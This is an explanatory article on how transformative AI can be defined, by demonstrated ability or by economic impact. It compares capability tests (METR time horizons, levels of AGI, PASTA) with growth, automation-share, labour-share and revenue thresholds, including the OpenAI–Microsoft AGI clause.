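# Defining transformative AI by demonstrated ability or by economic impact

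## What transformative AI means and why it needs a test

Transformative AI is AI that changes human life at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters, grantmakers and some economists use the term when they ask how soon such a change might come and how to prepare for it. They disagree on how to tell whether AI has become transformative. Some use a capability definition, under which AI is transformative once people have shown that it can do certain things, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Others use an impact definition, under which a measured economic quantity, such as growth or the share of work that machines do, has to cross a threshold. Surveys that worded the question differently have produced forecast dates decades apart.

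### Karnofsky's two definitions

The usual definition comes from an essay about where to give money. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was explaining why Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. His Definition 1, which he offered as a rough sketch, covers any AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". That leaves a great deal to judgment, so he added a Definition 2. Under it, AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

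- AI systems able to perform every necessary function of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology that people eventually come to see as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems able to do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of all wages, or both.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI, once it is advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

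Definition 1 is based on an effect, so no AI system meets it, however able, until the world has changed. Definition 2 is based mostly on abilities. The description about jobs is the clearest case, because systems would meet it as soon as they could do the work at the price, even if no employer had yet bought one. It also fixes the list of tasks at 2016, so the standard stays the same as jobs change. The description about scientists starts from an ability, but the resulting technology must then drive a transition, and nobody could confirm that until long afterwards. The description about surveillance and weapons is effectively about an effect, though it isn't worded as one.

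Karnofsky wrote that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the second would quite likely meet the first. If AI could do the tasks behind half the world's wages but every large government outlawed its use, it would meet Definition 2 but not Definition 1. AI could also meet Definition 1 without ever being able to do scientists' work alone, if it sped up research in one or two fields so much that an industrial revolution followed, with human scientists working beside it throughout.

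The rest of Karnofsky's essay uses Definition 2. Its best-known estimate, that transformative AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, was therefore largely a forecast of what AI would be able to do by 2036. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser later added in a footnote that the organisation did not necessarily expect an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution to have happened by then, but saw a decent chance that such an impact would be more or less locked in.

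People still conflate the two ideas. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, has an encyclopedia entry called *Transformative AI*, by plex, Yaakov T and Worley. The entry distinguishes the term from related ones because it refers to effects while they refer to capabilities, but then reproduces Definition 2.

### Why the term leaves out human-like breadth

Three related terms were already in use in 2016. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant, in the Wikipedia wording that Karnofsky quoted, a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human being can. High-level machine intelligence meant AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. All three definitions set a threshold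 by comparing AI with people across a wide range of work.

Karnofsky thought that a much narrower system might be enough. His main example was AI that speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did by reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, but remains poor at most other things people do. He counted such systems because their risks and benefits might differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. His forecast also depended on there being many routes to transformative AI, some of which would not require reproducing most of what a human brain does. He set aside questions about machine consciousness.

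The looser term isn't tied to a fixed list of abilities, so its meaning depends mostly on the size of the effect, and readers got that size wrong. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. He partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a similar-sounding phrase that usually refers to something much smaller. To correct the impression, he charted six long-run measures of human well-being and power. On that chart, the first industrial revolution dwarfed everything else in recorded history, including the Black Death, both world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

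Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* gives the figures behind the chart. World output per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy probably changed by no more than about five years over the whole pre-industrial period, then rose by about 36 years. Muehlhauser guessed that a universal cure for cancer would matter vastly less than AI that could automate most human labour.

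The same numbers suggest that even the industrial revolution, which serves as the yardstick, took decades to show up in world output. A similar transition could be hard to recognize as it happens. If output per person stood at 200 in 1800, it grew by about 0.8 percent a year over the next half-century and about 1.6 percent a year over the half-century after that. Historians usually date the revolution in Britain to between 1760 and 1830, but world statistics in 1830, had they existed, would have shown only modest growth, up from almost none. Muehlhauser also conceded that the industrial revolution might not have been the main cause of the later gains, and that the causal claim is hard to prove.

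### Degrees of transformation

Other writers had meanwhile defined the term differently. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected four definitions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Allan Dafoe's 2018 definition required radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Michael Horowitz's, from the same year, covered AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, and it didn't mention any effect on the world.

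Their remedy was a scale on which every level involves what they call practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. The levels differ in breadth (how many parts of life the change reaches) and extremity (how large it is for its time).

| Level | Reach of the change | Historical comparison | AI that might bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
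| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, with a general rise in productivity as one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces, automated decision-making |
| Radically transformative | The same breadth, and large enough to shift the basic measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together can do most economically relevant tasks |

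The scale is useful mainly because it separates electricity from the industrial revolution. Electricity is what economists call a general purpose technology, one that starts with much room for improvement and ends up with many uses and side benefits across the economy. Someone who expects AI to be like electricity and someone who expects another industrial revolution can both call it "transformative" and mean very different things. The scale's middle label is also confusing, because Karnofsky's transformative AI belongs in the bottom row.

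The scale is less useful for deciding whether a level has been reached. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define all three levels by the potential for change, because nobody can know in advance what effects a given system will have. An AI system could therefore belong in the bottom row while the economy continued as before. Irreversibility is also hard to observe unless someone tries to reverse the change and fails.

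### Turning a definition into a question

This kind of vagueness does much more harm in a forecast than in conversation. If one person gives transformative AI a 30 percent chance by 2035 and another gives it 70 percent, they may disagree about the future or only about what the term means, and without an agreed test, nobody will be able to tell later which of them was closer. Forecasters call the decision about how a question came out its "resolution", and they try to set the criteria for it in advance.

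It can be hard to tell whether a forecast has come true, even for small questions. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a bet from 2016 on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. As the deadline approached, the two sides could not tell who had won. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that at first gave its food away, so it was unclear whether it counted as a restaurant or was selling anything. They appointed an arbiter, who reached a decision but was still not certain of it. Defining transformative AI as "comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves much more room for dispute than the word "restaurant" did.

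Tight criteria can also fail by giving the wrong answer to the question people had in mind, even when everyone can see how they apply. Gil's example is a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, with the US Department of Defense as the required source. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to confirm the details for national security reasons, so the contract resolved as "no".

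The department's confirmation was a proxy, something observable that stands in for what the person asking cares about. Most forecasting questions rely on proxies, and many are harmless, such as using news reports to determine who won a presidential election. But a proxy is only as good as its link to the real target, and Gil points out that the strength of this link is hard to judge over long periods, because the organisation doing the reporting may change its methods or focus.

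The forecasting company FutureSearch says in *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* that the question "Will Waymo expand to London?" has no answer as written, because "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a permit to test its driverless cars or carrying a paying passenger, and these come months apart. The permit is closer to a test of what the cars can do, while the paying passenger is a test of use.

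The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, by which time it is too late to act on the answer, while questions that resolve soon may have little to do with the feared outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. It proposes clusters of early indicators, each correlated strongly with the distant outcome and only weakly with the other indicators. In one case, experts in 2015 nominated three early signs of a future in which AI causes major upheaval in white-collar work by about 2040. For questions that will not resolve for decades, the paper also proposes having skilled teams predict one another's forecasts, which gives quick feedback, but only about other forecasters' opinions.

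Both kinds of test for transformative AI can be seen as proxies for Definition 1. A demonstration of ability can come early, and a committee can check it in an afternoon, but AI may pass such a test without a transition following. An economic threshold, such as the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's roughly tenfold speed-up in world growth, comes much closer to measuring the transition itself. But it is reached late, and causes other than AI can affect the same figures.

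### The numbers that impact tests use

Most impact tests rely on a few official statistics. Real GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusted for price changes, and gross world product is the same total for the whole world. A test based on either figure needs to specify which estimate it uses and whether the growth rate is annualised. The first official estimate for the third quarter of 2026, in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026), had US real GDP growing at an annual rate of 3.4 percent. Four weeks later the bureau raised this to 4.3 percent. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) explains that much of the upward revision to investment came from software, mainly because of new data on software prices. A question about whether growth would exceed 4 percent would have resolved as "no" in October and "yes" in November. Both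 estimates are annualised rates. Output rose by 1.1 percent in the quarter, and 4.3 percent is the growth that a full year at that pace would produce.

Labour productivity is output per hour of work, so its growth is roughly the growth of output minus the growth of hours. In the second quarter of 2026, US business output outside farming rose at a rate of 1.7 percent and hours rose by 0.3 percent, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth at 1.4 percent. Labour productivity rises when workers become more skilled, and also when firms give them more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) removes both effects. It is output divided by a combined measure of labour and capital, and economists often read its growth as a rough sign of better technology and organisation. In 2025, output in US private business grew by 2.6 percent, combined inputs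 by 1.7 percent and TFP by 0.8 percent, with a small discrepancy due to rounding (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

The labour share is the part of income or output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Forecasters are interested in it because AI that replaces workers on a large scale might lower it. Whether the share has fallen below a given threshold can depend on how it is defined. For the second quarter of 2026, the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, cites an official series in which the labour share was 53 percent, but calculates from the national accounts that compensation was 50.4 percent of gross domestic income. Only the second figure is below a threshold of 52 percent.

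Suppose that AI systems pass a demanding test of ability in a year when growth, productivity and the labour share all look ordinary. One forecaster concludes that transformative AI has arrived but its economic effects have yet to show, while another concludes that the test left out something important. What can we learn from each kind of test when their results conflict?

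## Definitions by what AI systems can be shown to do

A test of ability is informative only if people agree on what counts as passing, and the usual phrases don't specify that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) identifies at least three unstated choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and how much access and effort each side gets.

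A full capability definition has five parts: the tasks, the human standard that AI must reach, the highest acceptable cost, the required reliability, and the person or body who judges. Changing any one of them can change when AI meets the definition.

### The five parts

The choice of tasks strongly affects when AI meets a definition, because a definition that covers every task is met only once AI can do the hardest one. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the combined forecast gave at least even odds within ten years for all but a handful. One exception was installing the electrical wiring in a new home, at 17 years. AI that cannot wire a house might still pass a test covering "most tasks", but it would fail one covering "every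 task". A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used "every or almost every task". This wording prevents a single hard task from determining the date, but it doesn't specify how many exceptions are allowed.

The human standard can be a typical person, a typical professional or someone near the top of the profession. Researchers at Google DeepMind have used two different comparison groups. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares AI with adults who already have the relevant skill. "Competent" AI performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of that group, "expert" AI the 90th and "exceptional" AI the 99th. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, whatever their skills. Most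 such adults cannot write a computer program, so a model that writes simple ones might beat 90 percent of this broader sample and still fall below the median programmer.

Definitions based on demonstrated ability can easily overlook cost. Suppose it costs $5,000 to have a system do a job that a person does for $500. The system already passes a test with no cost limit, but if the cost of running it halved every year, it would take a little over three years to match the human price.

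The reliability a definition requires can also shift the date. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long human experts take to finish it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it would succeed a given share of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives separate horizons for 50 percent and 80 percent success. In *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, tdo (2025) quotes METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. The longer horizon is about 5.5 times the shorter, or roughly two and a half doublings. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. If both horizons kept growing at that pace, a definition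 requiring 80 percent success would be met well over a year later than one requiring 50 percent for the same task length.

When a test covers many abilities, someone also has to decide how to combine the scores. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard and gives each system a total from 0 to 100 percent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) examines how such totals change with the method of averaging, which depends on an exponent p. For n scores x₁ to xₙ, an average of this kind is

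((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give more weight to the weakest abilities. A system that scores 90 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth has a total of 82 when p = 1, about 72 as p approaches 0, and 50 when p = −1. If the pass mark is 80, the system passes with p = 1 and fails with the other two values.

Aguilera Briones argues that a criterion is less fit to serve as a public standard if the company proposing it would profit from a particular verdict, though this alone doesn't make the criterion wrong. Aguilera Briones also applies several families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Under definitions based on economic substitution, it could not be judged without evidence that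 AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions and did all the scoring, so other judges might reach different results, but the exercise helps show how people can agree about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Four wordings

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers since 2016 about "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) justifies the cost condition by reasoning that the social consequences would be profound if machines could do all tasks more cost-effectively. The 2023 version tells respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being eligible for a jury. It also tells them to "think feasibility, not adoption", so machines could meet the definition even if shops kept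 human cashiers out of habit.

For the 39 narrower tasks, AI Impacts used an even looser idea of feasibility. A task counted if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in under a year, even if the lab chose not to. This standard works for a survey of opinion, but a judge who had to resolve the question would have nothing to test if nobody had built the system.

The same survey also asked about "full automation of labour", which it defined by occupations instead of tasks. The cost condition and the instruction about feasibility were the same, yet the combined forecast was about 70 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that some respondents may not have thought of physical work until the question mentioned occupations, or may have assumed that full automation requires adoption despite the instruction. If the second explanation is right, telling respondents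 to judge ability alone does not guarantee that they will.

Morris and colleagues drew the same distinction. After reviewing nine definitions of AGI, they proposed six rules for a good one, including "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Under this rule, a system counts as AGI if it is shown to do the required tasks at the required level, whether or not it is deployed. Their main reason is that deployment faces legal and social obstacles, and raises ethical and safety concerns, that have little to do with what the system can do. The rule also lets researchers test dangerous skills in isolation without first releasing the system.

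A system's potential is hard to judge because its performance can depend on who uses it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "expert" in theory but thought it might be only "competent" in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether to test a system with a specialist or an ordinary user. Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks to test and what share of them a general system must master. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

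In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two careful readers could disagree about whether AI had met this definition, because "most" could be measured in jobs, hours worked or wages, and "humans" could mean typical workers or the best ones. Morris and colleagues thought the definition fitted their "exceptional" level better than "competent". They also objected that economic value seems to imply deployment, since a capable system may never produce that value for legal or social reasons. However, the wording does not strictly require deployment, because a system could outperform people at work that nobody lets it do.

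That looseness mattered once money depended on the definition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to press reports in 2024, the two companies had agreed that this would happen only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. Strictly, that was still a test of ability, since the systems could pass before earning the money, but it had little to do with the range of work they could do. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the companies had agreed to have an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they agreed on payments that did not depend on OpenAI's technical progress, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead.

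Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines a narrower target, PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), as AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It can be one system or a collection, and it need not be good at anything else. Karnofsky thought it could still be transformative because the supply of human minds limits innovation. PASTA systems could copy themselves and have ideas for making more and better PASTA systems, which would produce further ideas.

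PASTA is close to the part about scientists in Karnofsky's 2016 definition, except that the resulting technology no longer has to drive a transition. There may be no clear day on which PASTA arrives, because Karnofsky expected many AI systems, each with its own source of revenue, to take on more and more research work until some set of them could do everything that had once needed a person. Anyone judging whether PASTA had arrived would have to assess the whole set, possibly across several companies.

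| Definition | Tasks | Human standard | Cost limit | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Included |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Most cognitive tasks | Median adult with the skill | None given | Not required |
| AGI (OpenAI) | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | None given | Unclear |
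| PASTA (Karnofsky) | Everything people do to advance science and technology | Good enough to replace them | None given | Wherever research needs it |

None of the four definitions specifies a required success rate or a judge, so anyone turning one into a forecasting question has to add both.

### The case for testing ability

The main argument for these definitions is that ability comes before economic impact. AI cannot take over accounting until it can do accounts, and even then the effect depends on firms buying it, regulators permitting it and managers reorganising work around it. Testing for ability can therefore give governments time to prepare, which they may lose if they wait for the change to appear in national statistics.

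Such a test also separates the state of the technology from other things that affect the economy. A ban on AI doctors would delay any effect on health care without making the systems worse at medicine. A recession could hide AI's contribution to growth and a boom could exaggerate it, but neither would change a model's score on a given set of tasks. Evaluators can also test a model within weeks of its completion and repeat the test if someone disputes the result.

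An ability has to exist before it can have effects, but weaker systems may have large effects before any system passes a demanding test of ability. OpenAI expects in its charter that AI will have broad societal impact before AGI, and Karnofsky similarly pictures many systems earning revenue on the way to PASTA. Someone who watches only for the final threshold could miss much of the change. Partly for this reason, Morris and colleagues prefer a series of levels to a single endpoint.

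Measurements of ability can also be revised, as GDP figures can. METR (2026) released a new set of tasks in January, and its estimates of time horizons changed. It reported that the work had highlighted the importance of defining the distribution of tasks it wanted to measure. A forecasting question based on time horizons would need to name the version of the task set.

### Four hard cases

Under a rule of potential over deployment, a model that meets the definition counts even if the company that built it never releases it and the public sees no change. Defenders of the rule can argue that such a model should count because the company can use it privately to speed up its own research, and a definition that required public use would register the change only later. Verification is a harder problem. In late 2026 METR examined how far AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic, one of the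 leading AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. Outsiders can thus get an independent verdict, but they have to take much of it on trust. A question that counts only publicly confirmed abilities avoids some of this difficulty but gives a later date.

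A system that does a job well but costs more than the person it would replace fails the test for high-level machine intelligence but may pass the other three. Those who leave cost out can argue that the first success matters most, because engineers can work on the price once they know the job is possible. That is a fair reason to record such demonstrations, but the price may not fall far enough. A definition used as a proxy for an economic transition seems to need a cost limit, which should cover failed attempts and human checking as well as computing.

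A system that succeeds once in a hundred tries would be a failure at surgery, but it can be useful for tasks where someone can easily pick out the success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 percent for 100 tries and 95 percent for 300. When software can check the answers, as it can with a formal mathematical proof, a developer can run the model many times. At $1 an attempt, a success would cost about $100 on average, plus the checking. If a person had to spend ten minutes checking each attempt, that would take nearly 17 hours per success on average. Retries also help little when the model makes the same mistake every time.

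Defenders of definitions based on demonstrated ability can accept a low success rate on some tasks if the definition applies to the whole process, including checking the answers, but they still need to state the success rate they require of that process. Morris and colleagues would not give a model full credit for writing code or doing mathematics unless its answers were reliably correct. Burnell and colleagues add that repeated runs on the same task can give very different results, so one impressive run is weak evidence of ability.

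The most serious difficulty is that a model may pass a benchmark without having the skill it is meant to measure. The model may have seen the answers in training, or it may use a tool that changes what the test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a memory test about historical events, which shows only that a system can search if it has access to the internet. Benchmark developers also often choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while much real work has no such answer. When METR recently added tasks that call for judgment, the models did less well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

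Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is very large. At 80 percent success, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the figure from work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the figure from work inside Google. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because Naam had to convert scores from a different index into time horizons, a step his critics have questioned. But even if the true gap were a third of that size, a forecaster who relied on the benchmarks would expect AI to handle long projects well before it could.

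Defenders usually answer that the tests should be better. Burnell and colleagues call for private questions that models cannot have seen, several formats for each ability, and independent audits. They also want the people compared with the AI to have the same tools. Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to. A system would fail if testers found things that people can typically do and it cannot, and a pass would become more convincing as the system succeeded at more new tasks.

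Better tests are expensive, and they get harder to write as models improve. Cotra reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the set. METR has since added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

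The more closely a test resembles a real job, the more it resembles a small trial of deployment. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still need to establish how scores on their ten mental faculties relate to performance at work. They recommend predicting economic effects by testing complete systems on the workflows in which people would use them.

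## Definitions by growth, automation share or revenue

Under an impact definition, a forecaster picks a statistic and a threshold, and AI counts as transformative once it has pushed the statistic past the threshold. This doesn't require a test of AI's abilities. Most proposals use economic growth, the share of work that machines do, or the revenue of AI companies. The proposed thresholds differ widely, even for the same statistic.

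### Growth

Cotra sets the most demanding growth threshold. She starts from the idea of software with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution, and measures that impact by growth in gross world product. Annual growth rose tenfold, from roughly 0.1 percent before 1700 to roughly 1 percent after 1850. The world economy now grows by 2 to 3 percent a year, so another tenfold acceleration would bring growth to 20 to 30 percent, assuming people used the software wherever it was profitable. Cotra considers this an extreme standard and notes that most economists think even 6 percent is implausible this century.

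Her number depends on treating the Industrial Revolution as a multiplication of the growth rate. The same change can be treated as an addition of about 0.9 percentage points, which today would raise world growth from 3 percent to about 4. Few people would call that a transformation, which is a reason to prefer the multiple, but the historical record fits either reading.

Some economists set a lower bar. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, who wrote *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, define transformative AI as AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). That leaves open whether three times is enough, and which country and period to use for the average. If the average is 1 percent a year, TFP growth would have to reach 3 to 5 percent.

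TFP growth is only part of output growth, so this figure needs converting before anyone can compare it with Cotra's. When TFP rises, output rises, people invest some of the extra output in machines and buildings, and output rises again. In the standard growth model with a constant workforce, the long-run result is

output growth = TFP growth / (1 − capital's share of income).

If capital earns a third of income, TFP growth of 3 to 5 percent becomes output growth of 4.5 to 7.5 percent.

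Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, offered a third benchmark in a 2025 interview with Patel (*Satya Nadella*). He argued that anyone who compares AI to the Industrial Revolution should expect comparable growth, and that "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%". In the same answer he also mentioned 7 percent, and 5 percent after inflation for the developed world. He did not make clear whether the 10 percent was before or after inflation. If it was before, and prices rose by 3 percent a year, real growth would be just under 7 percent.

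Doubling times make these rates easier to compare. An economy growing at a rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Yearly growth in output | Period or threshold | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | World before 1700 | About 690 |
| 1% | World after 1850 | 70 |
| 3% | World today, at the upper end | 23 |
| 4.5–7.5% | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, converted from TFP | 16 to 10 |
| 5% | Nadella, developed world after inflation | 14 |
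| 10% | Nadella, whole world | 7 |
| 20–30% | Cotra, whole world | 3.8 to 2.6 |

The published thresholds range from 3 percent to 30 percent, a factor of ten. Part of that gap comes from comparing TFP with output, but after conversion the factor is still between six and seven. Because growth compounds, an economy growing at 4.5 percent becomes 2.4 times as large over 20 years, while one growing at 10 percent becomes nearly 7 times as large and one growing at 30 percent about 190 times. Someone who expects 4.5 percent growth and someone who expects 30 percent can both say that they expect transformative growth.

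A TFP threshold can also miss an explosion in output. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) consider machines that can replace people throughout the economy, including in building more machines. If land and other natural resources earn 5 percent of income, capital's share rises from 33 percent to 95 percent. The divisor in the formula above falls from 0.67 to 0.05, so TFP growth of 1 percent produces output growth of 20 percent instead of 1.5 percent. In this model, the world would reach Cotra's threshold while TFP grew at its usual pace, because nearly all the growth would come from having more machines.

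Official growth figures for one country arrive fairly soon. US agencies publish GDP and labour productivity every quarter, and TFP once a year. Labour productivity is an imperfect substitute for TFP because a boom in building data centres could raise it even if technology did not improve. World totals take longer because the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have to assemble them from national accounts of uneven quality.

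An ordinary boom can also come close to the low thresholds. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' revised figure for US growth in the third quarter of 2026 was an annual rate of 4.3 percent, not far below Nadella's 5 percent for the developed world. A question about a low threshold therefore needs to average growth over several years, which delays the answer by the same amount. Nobody would mistake growth of 25 percent for an ordinary boom, and waiting for a three-year average in that case would delay the result until the world economy had almost doubled.

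### Automation share

Statistical agencies count jobs, hours and pay, but none publishes the share of work that machines do. A forecaster has to work out separately which tasks AI has taken over.

Whether AI has passed an automation threshold depends first on whether work is measured in tasks, hours or wages. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and 1,000 workers who all work the same hours. Ninety of the tasks are routine and employ 700 people at $20 an hour. The other ten employ 300 people at $60 an hour. If AI takes over the routine tasks, it has automated 90 percent of tasks and 70 percent of hours, but only 44 percent of wages, because routine work accounted for $14,000 of the $32,000 in total hourly wages. If the threshold is half of all work, AI has passed it by tasks and hours but not by wages. Karnofsky's 2016 description doesn't require a choice between jobs and wages, because most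 of either is enough.

Suppose next that all 700 people find other work. As the population gets richer, it buys more of what the ten remaining tasks produce, so 200 people move into those. The other 500 take up fifty new tasks. Total employment is still 1,000. AI does 90 percent of the tasks on the original list and 60 percent of the 150 tasks on an updated list. If the list includes only tasks that people currently do for pay, AI does none of them, and that would stay true however many more tasks it took over.

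A fixed list makes the figures comparable from year to year, but it gradually becomes less relevant. A list fixed in 1800, when most people worked on farms, would now be mostly automated in economies where most working-age adults have jobs. A regularly updated list describes the present better, but the automated share may never reach 90 percent, even with very able machines, if people keep finding new things to do for one another. Anyone writing a question about automation share should therefore include the list, or at least its date.

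Machines can also reach a 90 percent share without taking over any task from people. If people do $100 worth of work and machines add $900 worth that nobody did before, machines account for 90 percent of the total and people earn as much as before. Trammell and Korinek make a similar point about horses. Motor vehicles reduced the share of tasks that horses did, but total real spending on horses has since risen and fallen without approaching zero. They cite a conjecture by Korinek that people may stay in demand for work such as childcare, sport and religious services, where customers care that a human does it.

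The labour share of income is the closest official statistic to a measure of automation. Trammell and Korinek treat a roughly constant labour share and steady growth in output per person as two long-standing regularities of industrial economies. In their models, if machines can readily replace labour throughout production, growth speeds up and the labour share falls towards zero. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe a related result by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which the share approaches zero even though people keep some economic role.

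A threshold for the labour share would at least use a published statistic, but a low share needn't mean workers have become poorer. If the share fell from 60 percent to 6 percent while output grew twentyfold, total pay would double. A steady share doesn't rule out a transformation either. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which self-replicating machines drive rapid growth while labour's share of consumer-goods production stays fixed. They set the case aside because it depends on a very specific form of the production function.

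### Revenue

Money is easier to count than tasks. The best-known monetary threshold was the $100 billion profit test in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, which measured total profit rather than yearly profit. According to Willison's account of press reports, $100 billion was also the most that OpenAI's earliest investors could claim, so the threshold came from their investment terms. If they had negotiated a limit twice as high, the same systems would have needed to generate twice as much profit to count as AGI.

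The test was much harder to meet because it counted profit rather than revenue. At the time of the reports, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect a yearly profit until 2029, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts the company's operating loss in the latest quarter at $13.5 billion. But its revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, so a revenue test with the same threshold would be met in only two years at that pace. The contract as reported also gave no method for deciding whether systems could generate profits they had not yet earned.

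After handing verification to an expert panel, the companies confirmed in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. Two months later they replaced the arrangement with dates and a limit on payments. By then, with billions of dollars at stake, they had tried both a financial test and an expert panel. Under the terms announced by Microsoft (2026), its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, while Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI.

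Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter and $33.2 billion over the first nine months of the year, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026). It also returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier and some 20 percent below the company's target, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), which cites the *Wall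 Street Journal*.

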